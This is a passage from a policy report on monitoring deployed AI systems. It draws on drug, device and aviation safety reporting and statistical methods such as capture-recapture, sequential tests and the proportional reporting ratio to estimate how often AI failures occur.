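The authority could measure what share of failures schools report, but this would be expensive. Independent examiners could re-mark a random sample of essays and check how many of the bad marks they find had already been reported. If schools had reported two out of every 100, as in System B, the authority could divide the six reports by 0.02 to estimate 300 failures. However, six reports are too few for a precise estimate, and the examiners would need to check tens of thousands of essays to find 100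 bad marks. With a sample that large, they could calculate the failure rate directly, without using the reports. Re-marking is most practical for common failures, and for rare ones the authority may have to rely on reports and accept a wide margin of error.

### Weighting by the chance of taking part

If some kinds of deployer are less likely to take part, the authority can give more weight to the deployers of those kinds that do. It weights each participant by one divided by its chance of participating, so a school with a 5% chance represents 20 schools.

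Suppose 1,000 schools each mark the same number of essays. The grader makes errors on 1% of essays at the 200 large schools and on 4% at the 800 small ones, so the true overall rate is 3.4%. Half of the large schools take part, but only 5% of the small ones.

| | Large schools | Small schools |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in the country | 200 | 800 |
| Chance of taking part | 50% | 5% |
| Schools in the pool | 100 | 40 |
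| Weight of each | 2 | 20 |
| Error rate | 1% | 4% |

The unweighted average of the 140 schools in the pool is about 1.9%. With the weights, the 100 large schools count as 200 and the 40 small schools as 800, which gives the correct 3.4%.

Weighting works only if the small schools that take part resemble those that do not. If the 40 volunteers have unusually careful staff and an error rate of 2%, the weighted estimate falls to 1.8%, and no one could detect the mistake from the pooled records. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few participants, since those 40 schools supply 80% of the weight. It can't correct for groups that have no chance of taking part, such as schools that have stopped using the grader.

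The same method can correct a deliberately uneven sample. Outcome data are expensive to collect, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests choosing for expert review the cases about which a model is most uncertain. This can reveal deterioration sooner, because models often perform worst on such cases, but their error rate will usually be higher than the system's overall rate. To estimate the overall rate, the clinic needs to give every case some chance of selection, including those the model is confident about, and record that chance.

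### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that they cannot calculate true incidence from reports alone, so analysts look for events that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

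An authority could do the same with essay graders. Suppose 30 of its 200 reports about one grader concern low marks for second-language pupils, compared with 50 of its 1,000 reports about all other graders.

PRR = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3

The problem's share of reports is three times as large for this grader as for the others. This is a signal, but it doesn't mean the grader makes the error three times as often.

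The ratio is not distorted if one grader's users report everything more readily than other users do, or if all teachers report unfair marks more readily than slow software. It is misleading when one grader's users are especially likely to report one problem, perhaps because a newspaper has written about that grader and second-language pupils. Schools with many second-language pupils will also report the problem more often, whatever grader they use.

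Reports of other failures also affect the ratio. If an outage prompts another 400 reports about the first grader, complaints about second-language pupils fall from 15% to 5% of its reports and the PRR falls from 3 to 1, so the signal disappears even though the unfair marks continue. A grader three times as bad as its competitors in every respect also has a PRR of 1 for every problem, so the method cannot identify a product that is equally poor in all respects.

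Authorities should be careful when they compare products that have been on sale for different lengths of time. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a review of US reports about heart catheters, warns that time on the market, the number of procedures and manufacturers' reporting practices all distort such comparisons. A newly released grader may attract many reports about setup, which would make reports of unfair marks a smaller share of its total.

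### Capture-recapture

Two incomplete lists of incidents can provide an estimate of how many are on neither. Ecologists developed the method to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch bear marks. Suppose schools have reported 60 incidents to an authority, the provider's support desk has recorded 50, and 20 are on both lists. The schools' reports include 20 of the support desk's 50 incidents, or 40%. If they also include 40% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a slightly lower figure:

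(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 147

The two lists contain 90 different incidents, so about 57 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful here, because a teacher who complains to the provider may send the authority a copy. If that raised the overlap from 20 to 40, the estimate would fall to about 75, even though the number of incidents hadn't changed. If teachers instead each complained to only one place and the overlap was only five, the estimate would rise to about 518. The method also needs accurate matching, because an incident recorded under different essay numbers on the two lists would reduce the apparent overlap and inflate the estimate.

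Failures that no teacher notices cannot appear on either list, so 147 is at best an estimate of the number of failures of the kind teachers notice.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents' logs, with a known true count. Programs replayed recorded agent sessions while the experimenter repeatedly shut down the components that delivered two kinds of log simultaneously. A third source showed the effects of the agents' actions, such as changed files and sent messages. With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, many of them apparently disrupted when the laptop slept or ran low on battery. Counting all of those as misses would leave 269 of 300, too few to show that the method met the study's 90% target.

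When the estimate used only the two logs that had failed together, its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose more of the actions that the third source could not show. Raising that loss by a fifth cut the share of intervals containing the true number to 19% but barely widened the intervals, so an analyst would have had no warning. Theodoro concludes that analysts have to check the conditions for a reliable count by examining how the records are created, because they cannot tell from the estimate itself that it has failed.

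Reports to the authority and complaints to the provider both depend on a teacher noticing something, so they can fail together, as the two logs did. Results from re-marking randomly selected work would be a better second list. Kolomiiets declined to estimate how many aviation accidents were missing from the combined data because that data already included the compilations that could have served as independent lists.

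### Looking at the data every month

A regulator that checks pooled records every month will eventually find something unusual by chance. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the regulator runs such a test on each month's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it tests 300 schools separately, it can expect 15 false alarms every month. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that ordinary tests require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance, so checking the data early and continuing to collect more if nothing appears invalidates the result.

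Sequential tests avoid this problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes one that multiplies together numbers called e-values, which average at most 1 if the system is working acceptably. Suppose an authority accepts an error rate of 1% in an essay grader and wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. The running product starts at 1. Each wrong mark multiplies it by 3, because wrong marks are three times as likely at the higher rate. Each acceptable mark multiplies it by about 0.98, which is 97% divided by 99%.

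The authority raises an alarm if the total reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted false-alarm chance of 0.05. As long as the true error rate stays at 1%, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. After 100 essays, the total is about 0.4 if one mark was wrong and about 35 if five were, in which case the authority should investigate.

Averaging the totals from different schools gives a valid test of whether all the schools are working acceptably, even if their errors are related. But if only one school among 300 is bad and the others add nothing to the average, its total would have to reach about 6,000 to bring the average to 20. A pooled alarm is therefore slow to detect a problem at one school.

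These guarantees depend on how the errors arise. If one badly worded exam question causes the grader to misjudge 30 essays in a row, the total will pass 20 even if the average error rate over the year is below 1%. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran sequential detectors on real series of forecasts, and one type raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the installed detector on data known to be free of faults, counting its alarms and checking whether successive results depend on each other. In its experiments, the damage came from an automatic response to the alarms, so an authority should have someone investigate before it orders a provider to change the software.

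Luis and colleagues used another sequential method, a cumulative sum chart. For each X-ray, the chart compared the AI's output with what the researchers expected for a patient of that age and sex, and added up the evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. They set the alarm limits by simulating 5,000 sequences with no change, so that about 5% would give a false alarm. At the one trust with usable data, most types of finding were stable and a few produced signals. Some of these signals may have been due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts without adjusting for how many they ran. A signal could also mean that patients were sicker, since the charts did not include the correct diagnoses.

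### Software versions and local settings

Pooling assumes that the records describe the same system under reasonably similar conditions. An update can break that assumption and reverse the conclusion. In the invented example below, schools use version 1 of a grader mostly for native speakers and version 2 equally for native speakers and second-language pupils.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
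| Errors, native speakers | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Errors, second-language pupils | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 5,000 (8%) |
| All errors | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 440 of 10,000 (4.4%) |

Version 2 is better for both groups, but its overall error rate is more than twice as high because it marks more of the difficult essays. An authority with only the totals might order the provider to return to the worse version. If the records did not include the version, the authority would see only a combined error rate of 3.15%, which is not the rate of either version.

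Local settings cause similar trouble. One clinic may set its alert to page a nurse at a score of 6 and another at 8. The second will usually have fewer false alarms and miss more patients, even if both use the same software. Clinics can't avoid this by all adopting one hospital's setting, because their patients and workflows differ. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that hospitals cannot directly transfer thresholds from a single site.

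A central monitor can also miss a fault at one site when it averages that site's results with the others. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated changes in a cancer model's outputs, with four data sources standing in for four hospitals. A monitor that pooled all the outputs detected 55% of the changes, while separate monitors that compared each hospital with its own past results detected 86%. The pooled monitor raised fewer false alarms, with none in 93% of the batches without a change, compared with 86% for the separate monitors. These figures are only a rough guide because the simulation was small, with baselines of just 11 and 14 patients at two of the hospitals. They still suggest that an authority should ask for results by site as well as a national total.

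Analysts can remove some local differences statistically. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for models that predict whether borrowers will repay. It takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the loans that defaulted were the ones the model had rated as risky. A recession that raises every borrower's risk in the same way therefore causes no alarm. In winter, when more patients deteriorate, a clinic could similarly check whether its alert still gave the highest scores to the patients who deteriorated. But this check would not detect a problem if all the scores had become too low by the same amount, which could cause nurses to miss deteriorating patients.

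An alternative is to ask deployers for separate counts by version, setting and group of people, but this soon brings back the problem of small numbers. If the 300 clinics use five versions of the alert with four settings each, their 60 failures average only three for each of the 20 combinations. As a compromise, hierarchical models estimate a rate for each combination and pull estimates based on little data towards the overall average. That improves the estimates if the combinations are broadly alike, but it could also make the one clinic with a misconfigured laboratory feed look almost normal.

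## What have adverse-event reporting systems achieved?

For decades, regulators of medicines and medical devices have relied on adverse-event reports that are incomplete, uneven in quality and rarely accompanied by a count of how many people used the product. The reports have exposed dangers, but most of the events these systems are meant to collect never reach a regulator. US hospitals are the closest precedent for deployers under the AI Act because they are legally required to report deaths and serious injuries involving the devices they use, though many have not done so.

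### From a doctor's report to a regulator's decision

A British doctor who suspects that a medicine caused a patient's liver failure can send a report called a Yellow Card to the MHRA, the medicines regulator. The doctor gives the medicine, dose, dates and reaction, and does not need proof that the medicine was the cause. Britain set up the scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers must report serious cases they learn of.

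Agency staff record each reaction under a standard term, so that "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" count together, and check for duplicate reports. They then look for a signal using measures like the proportional reporting ratio. If they find one, assessors read the individual cases to see, for example, whether the patients were taking anything else, and look for support in trials and published studies. The agency can then add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the medicine, or suspend its sale.

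The other large drug systems work much the same way. American doctors can report to the FDA or the manufacturer, and both kinds of report go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In the EU, companies and national authorities send reports to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database, and a committee of experts assesses the signals.

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) requires health care providers to report certain events after vaccination, whether or not they blame the vaccine. Some of the millions of people vaccinated each year would have fallen ill anyway, so many reports describe coincidences. VAERS can still detect rare harms quickly. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which the bowel folds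 into itself. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

Manufacturers do more of the reporting for medical devices. A US hospital that suspects a device contributed to a death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, according to *Power Morcellator Medical Devices*, a 2017 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless it doesn't know who that is. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, which publishes device reports in its MAUDE database. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, an entry gives the device, the type of event, the dates, a short description and any comments from the manufacturer.

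In the EU, too, device reports come mainly from manufacturers. The Medical Device Regulation sets them deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, which closely resemble those in the AI Act. A manufacturer that corrects a device already in use sends its customers a "field safety notice", which national authorities publish.

| System | Who must report | Who else may report |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card (UK medicines) | Manufacturers | Doctors, patients |
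| FAERS (US medicines) | Manufacturers | Doctors, patients |
| EudraVigilance (EU medicines) | Manufacturers, national authorities | Doctors and patients, through either of these |
| VAERS (US vaccines) | Manufacturers, health care providers for listed events | Anyone |
| MAUDE (US devices) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Doctors, patients |
| EU device vigilance | Manufacturers | Health professionals and patients, though some national laws oblige hospitals |

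### Power morcellators

The FDA's response to power morcellators shows both what reports can achieve and how late they can arrive. A power morcellator uses spinning blades to cut up fibroids, benign growths in the womb, so that a surgeon can remove them through a small incision. If a supposed fibroid is actually cancer, the blades can spread the cancer through the abdomen.

When the FDA cleared the first power morcellator for sale in 1991, it knew the tool could spread tissue. It believed that few women with fibroids had a hidden cancer, and published estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the danger of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. Yet the FDA received no reports of the device spreading cancer until December 2013.

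The FDA then moved fairly fast. A review team began weekly meetings in January 2014. In April the agency estimated that 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery had an unsuspected sarcoma, the type of cancer in question, and discouraged using the device in these operations. In November it warned against using the device for most women with fibroids and recommended a prominent warning on the label. The manufacturers of all ten affected products still on the market in 2016 had added this warning. By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of cancer that had spread.

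The reports prompted the investigation, but the FDA could not calculate the 1 in 350 figure from them because they did not show how many women had undergone the operation. It took the figure from nine earlier studies. Some professional societies disagreed with the FDA, and more reports would not have settled the disagreement. One society thought that 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000 was more accurate, and two worried that women would be pushed into open surgery, which has its own risks.

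Hospitals were slow to report partly because the device had not broken. The first report came from a patient, Amy Reed, according to a congressman quoted in The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm*. Reed, a doctor, had the operation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in October 2013. Another woman whose cancer spread had undergone the same procedure there over a year earlier, but the hospital had not reported her case. A spokeswoman later explained that "the device functioned as expected". RAPS reports that the two hospitals and one physician group GAO asked about this gave much the same explanation.

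The FDA dealt with this in November 2014 by stating that the spread of an unsuspected cancer counted as a reportable serious injury. AI deployers may need similar guidance on what to report, because a firm whose recruiters read only the ten highest-ranked CVs could also say that its software had functioned as expected.

### How much goes unreported

Researchers can measure under-reporting by monitoring a group of patients closely, counting their drug reactions and checking how many were reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

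The spread of the estimates is as much of a problem as the median. The middle half ran from 82% to 98%, which means people reported between 2% and 18% of reactions. Within that range, 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, so a regulator can't multiply its reports by a standard correction factor.

Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the severe skin reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients. Local practice apparently affects reporting a great deal, although this centre may be unusual.

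Unreported adverse events are often already documented in patients' medical records. A 2025 paper, *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, cites an estimate that over 95% of the safety events documented there are missing from official records. If that is right, a regulator could learn far more by searching patients' charts than by reminding doctors to fill in forms.

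Collisions between aircraft and wildlife are unusually well reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2015 study by Dolbeer estimating that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's database. Reporting is voluntary, so a legal duty cannot explain the high rate. Several groups of people can report the same strike, and at least ten other systems supplement the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and extra details for another 7%.

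A bird strike is also easy to recognise. It may leave a dent, blood on the windscreen or a carcass on the runway, and the cause is clear. A drug reaction is harder to recognise because it may look like the illness the drug was meant to treat. Most AI errors are more like drug reactions. An unfairly low exam mark looks like any other low mark, so a school should not expect its teachers to report 91% of such errors, however many reporting channels it provides.

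### Hospitals with a duty to report

In 1990, Congress required US hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. Twenty-five years later, the FDA learned from public accounts that morcellators and duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat, had harmed patients. Some duodenoscopes had spread drug-resistant bacteria between patients. FDA officials searched MAUDE for the hospitals' reports but could not find them.

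Starting in December 2015, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals. Twelve had failed to report deaths or serious injuries promptly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. Massachusetts General Hospital had delayed reporting two deaths by 10 and 18 months. Huntington Memorial Hospital in California did not tell the FDA or the manufacturer about a patient's death, even though tests had linked the patient's infection to 14 others caused by contaminated duodenoscopes. Two hospitals in Rochester, New York, had no written procedure for reporting, according to The Cancer Letter.

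Some hospitals objected. The University of California's hospital in Los Angeles said it had reported its cases promptly and that the FDA wanted duplicates through a separate system. The figure of 12 of 17 also does not represent the whole country, because the agency chose hospitals where it knew of harm from the two devices (RAPS, 2016). But Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, did not think these hospitals were unusual. He believed some others reported little or nothing, based on the number of reports the agency received. Staff often did not know the reporting rules or had no training in them.

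The FDA published the findings but imposed no penalties. Shuren acknowledged that the agency had not enforced the reporting duty on all hospitals, and that universal reporting might add little while taking money from patient care. Congress had partly accepted this argument in 1997, when it told the agency to develop a system based on reports from a representative group of hospitals. The FDA had recruited a group but had never issued the regulation that would release the others, so every hospital still had to report.

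This is discouraging for the AI Act because Article 26(5) gives deployers a similar duty. The inspected hospitals included some of the richest in the United States, and many of their cases involved deaths or serious infections. A school or a small firm will have fewer staff for the task and less obvious harm to report. Authorities will probably receive very few notices if they only announce the duty and wait.

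### MedSun

The group the FDA recruited, the Medical Product Safety Network (MedSun), began in 2002. FDA's *MedSun* describes how it works. Hospitals submit reports online and can look up their past reports. The FDA encourages them to report close calls and potential hazards as well as injuries. FDA staff then contact the hospital to find out what happened, and share the lessons with other hospitals without naming the one that reported.

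In *Adverse Event Program for Medical Devices* (2020), a request to continue the MedSun programme, the FDA expected 300 sites to send an average of 18 reports each a year, or 5,400 in total. About 90% of MedSun reports were voluntary. At that rate, each site would send fewer than two mandatory reports a year and about 16 that the law did not require. The voluntary reports helped the FDA detect problems early, and MedSun reports were often its first indication that a device was causing trouble.

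Hospitals receive no payment. Each report took about half an hour to complete, and the FDA spent about $32 a year per hospital on posters and badge cards to remind staff to report. The main expense was the FDA's own work. The programme employed the equivalent of 20 full-time staff and cost about $3.5 million a year, or roughly $650 per expected report, although the money also paid for training and recruitment.

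Feedback appears to be one reason why hospitals take part. According to 24x7's *From the Biomed's Mouth to the FDA's Ears*, hospital equipment engineers valued MedSun because they heard back about their reports, whereas they could not tell whether anyone had acted on an ordinary report. Some hospitals joined but did not report, and in its early years the programme planned to replace them, according to the trade magazine MDDI (2005).

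MedSun was still operating in August 2026 with more than 300 facilities, according to FDA (2026). It is good evidence that a regulator can get detailed accounts from organisations that use a product if the regulator employs people to talk to them. It can't show how often a device fails across the country, because the participating hospitals volunteered and don't count every use.

An AI authority could recruit 300 schools in the same way and learn a lot about how essay graders fail, but not how often.

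### AI devices in MAUDE

MAUDE already contains reports about AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked a set of 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Four product categories accounted for 82%. (The paper's text gives an even higher concentration, with over 98% of events in fewer than five devices, but its own table does not support that figure.)

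Babic and colleagues point out that these two products are not necessarily dangerous, since nobody knows how often people used them and their manufacturers may be diligent about reporting. Some problems reported as glucose-meter faults were caused by users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

Counts of adverse-event reports can mislead. The two reports classified as deaths both concerned the glucose meter, but this AI device was not known to have caused either death. In one case, a user's wife phoned to report her husband's death, and the company later clarified that it was unrelated to the meter. In the other, the user had many health problems, and her husband gave no indication that the meter was involved.

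An entry about a heart scan has a similar flaw. The analysis software gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company filed an injury report, but it investigated and blamed a human analyst. These are errors of over-reporting, so a system that misses most events can still contain inaccurate reports.

Many entries also lack the details an investigator would need first. The table compares the AI reports with MAUDE reports in general.

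| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

When a report omits the location, the FDA can't tell whether ten failures happened at one hospital with a badly configured system or at ten different hospitals. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill such gaps but gave up because the user would not answer. A year later, anyone else would struggle to reconstruct details that the deployer could easily have recorded on the day.

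Few adverse-event reports on AI devices contain much information about the AI itself. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have involved hardware faults, such as a broken cable, or algorithm errors that the reporter did not suspect.

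Reuters also examined TruDi, a system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. At least ten patients in the later reports were injured, including two who allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. The increase is a signal, but Reuters does not give the number of operations before and after the change, and the reports do not establish whether the AI contributed. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence that it did.

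Other analyses suggest that problems often begin before the algorithm runs. In 266 MAUDE reports covered by Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% of events involved acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device, including its algorithms. Human factors made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients. A hospital can often explain such events better than the manufacturer can, because its own staff took the scan or entered the measurements.

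Most AI devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for reports about 903 devices up to August 2024, using product and manufacturer names. They found MAUDE reports for 52. They also searched field safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, 22 appeared in neither source.

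The 22 recalls among devices with no reports show that an absence of reports is poor evidence of safety. They don't show that surveillance missed 22 dangerous products, because a manufacturer may have found the fault through its own tests and recalled the device before it hurt anyone, and a search by name can miss reports that spell the name differently. The reports that existed carried some information. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. But some of those reports may have followed the recall, and those could not have warned anyone of it.

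A deeper difficulty, according to Babic and colleagues, is that a single case may not show that a device's predictions are wrong. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The estimates are badly wrong, but any one patient without the disease could have been among the expected 20%, so a doctor who sees only that patient has nothing to report. Doctors who find a device unhelpful may also stop using it without telling anyone, since a useless prediction is not a malfunction.

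Individual reports are more useful for failures that one person can recognise. Two of the 943 concerned a monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, but the fault could have killed someone if it had happened again. Two reports would barely show up in a chart of totals, so an authority has to employ people to read each report. For failures that one person can't recognise, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. Manufacturers could report changes in training data from their own files, but would often need hospitals' data for the other two.

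### Searching records instead of waiting

Regulators added active surveillance because passive reporting works badly when the harm a product causes is also common for other reasons. The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known example. Heart attacks are frequent among the older people who took it, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching health records, which became Sentinel.

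The CDC had begun something similar for vaccines in 1990. Its Vaccine Safety Datalink works with several large health care organisations whose records show which members received a vaccine and which later needed treatment. Researchers can compare rates of illness in people who had different vaccines, or in the same people at different times. They can also repeat the comparison as new data arrive, using sequential tests that limit false alarms.

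In 2008 the Datalink detected a problem with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. It caused about one extra fever-related seizure in toddlers for every 2,300 doses, compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Many toddlers have such seizures for other reasons, so VAERS reports alone could not have shown that the combined vaccine caused more of them. US vaccine advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine.

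Sentinel lets FDA scientists answer questions without collecting patients' records in one place. Insurers and health systems first convert their own data to a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital admission looks the same in each database. FDA scientists then define a question, such as how many new users of a drug had a stomach bleed within 90 days, and choose which other patients to compare them with. A coordinating centre turns the question into a program and sends it to each organisation. Each organisation keeps its patients' files, runs the program on its own computers, checks the output and returns mainly totals, which the centre combines.

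The FDA's Sentinel pilot programme helped correct a misleading signal about dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The FDA had received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran. Doctors seldom reported bleeding caused by warfarin because they had known about it for decades, but they did report it with the new drug. The pilot compared new users of both drugs, and in 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran.

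That first analysis made only limited adjustments for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, published in 2014, found that dabigatran users had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin users, but more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel. The reports correctly indicated that dabigatran could cause serious bleeding, but they could not show how it compared with warfarin, which doctors needed to know to choose between the drugs.

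Sentinel could make the comparison because insurers record each prescription under a standard code and each hospital admission under a diagnosis. Device records have often lacked a code for the exact product. After the 2016 inspections, Shuren hoped hospitals would add unique device identifiers to their electronic records so that software could search for harm. The American Hospital Association (2017) supported the idea and hoped it would allow the FDA to change or even abolish the existing reporting duty. The association represents hospitals, which have to file the reports, so it had an interest in ending that duty. Active surveillance would also have missed the first morcellator cases if nobody had thought to ask whether the device spread cancer.

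For AI, a search would need the software version as well as the product's identifier. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had undergone software-version updates. The search would also need a record of whether the clinician saw the result, which insurance claims do not include. Schools and employers are further behind because they have no shared codes that a program could use to count unfair marks or wrongly rejected applicants.

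## What happens when regulators collect routine operating data?

FDA scientists use Sentinel to query records that hospitals and insurers keep for their own purposes. Other regulators and professional bodies receive operating data continuously, most of it about flights, decisions or scans in which nothing went wrong. This arrangement is the closest precedent for sharing AI logs. Unlike event reports, the data can supply the totals needed to calculate how often things go wrong, but its value depends on how the organisations sending it fill in each field.

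The table compares five programmes. The US crash reports describe events rather than routine operation, but many come from cars that constantly transmit data, so they show how telemetry affects which failures a regulator hears about.

| Programme | Who supplies the data | Form | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOQA and ASIAS, US aviation | Airlines, voluntarily | Measurements from each flight | Each airline sees its own, the regulator sees pooled results | Safety analysis, with tight limits on enforcement |
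| Data4Safety, EU aviation | Airlines, authorities and other partners | Flight data, incident reports, air traffic, weather | Partners, as pooled results | Safety analysis |
| DSA Transparency Database, EU | Online platforms, by law | One record per moderation decision | Anyone | Public scrutiny and enforcement |
| Crash reporting order, US | Named car makers and operators, by law | One form per crash | Anyone, with some fields hidden | Finding defects, ordering recalls |
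| Assess-AI, US radiology | Hospitals and imaging practices, voluntarily | AI result and radiologist's report for each scan | Each site and the registry | Quality control at each site |

### Airlines and flight recorders

Airlines use aircraft but do not build them, so their position is much like that of AI deployers. An airliner records thousands of measurements on every flight, such as speed, altitude and flap position. Many US airlines run a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, which *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) defines as the voluntary, routine collection and analysis of this data. Software searches ordinary flights for events such as an approach that was too fast. The aviation researcher Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that analysts can notice approaches to a particular runway becoming riskier before a crash occurs there.

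The data includes uneventful flights, so it can be used to calculate how often a problem occurs. An airline that finds 60 fast approaches in 20,000 landings has a fast-approach rate of 0.3%. Accident records rarely allow this calculation. The combined accident data that Kolomiiets assembled has no count of flights, and only 41.5% of its records name the operator.

A single airline can't tell whether 0.3% is unusual, so in 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), according to FAA (2021). At first, analysts queried data that stayed on the airlines' own servers (Flight Safety Foundation), an arrangement much like Sentinel's. Twenty US airlines were routinely analysing flight data at the time. By 2019, ASIAS members included 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators and five manufacturers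 (National Business Aviation Association, 2019), though members could also contribute written reports.

Airlines send their data to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE removes information that identifies each airline and combines the data, according to NBAA (2017). MITRE may use the data only to share information as the ASIAS board directs. An airline can compare its own rate with the industry's, and the FAA sees the industry's rate without the airlines' names.

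A separate US regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, limits enforcement. An airline with an FAA-approved FOQA programme must give the agency aggregate data and tell it about corrective action. In return, the FAA may not use the data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. (Pilots who report their own mistakes have other protections.)

ASIAS has led to specific changes. According to ASIAS, analysis of cockpit warnings about nearby terrain led to three new safety measures. In 2014 a joint government and industry team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident or incident prompting them. The FAA also used the data that year to warn airlines about take-offs with the wing flaps retracted or still moving. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counted 19 safety measures in all. The number of accidents they prevented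 is harder to estimate, because US airlines were already very safe and were also improving in other ways.

Regulators also may not act on the data they have. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Accident investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there, and the FAA already had this information before the collision.

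An AI authority would lose more by removing the operator's name. If 300 schools sent anonymous error rates for an essay grader, the authority might learn that 30 had a serious problem but not which 30. It could still act against the provider if the records included the product's name and version. It would also need each school's settings to check whether those 30 schools used the same ones, but a school with unusual settings might then be easy to identify.

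### Data4Safety

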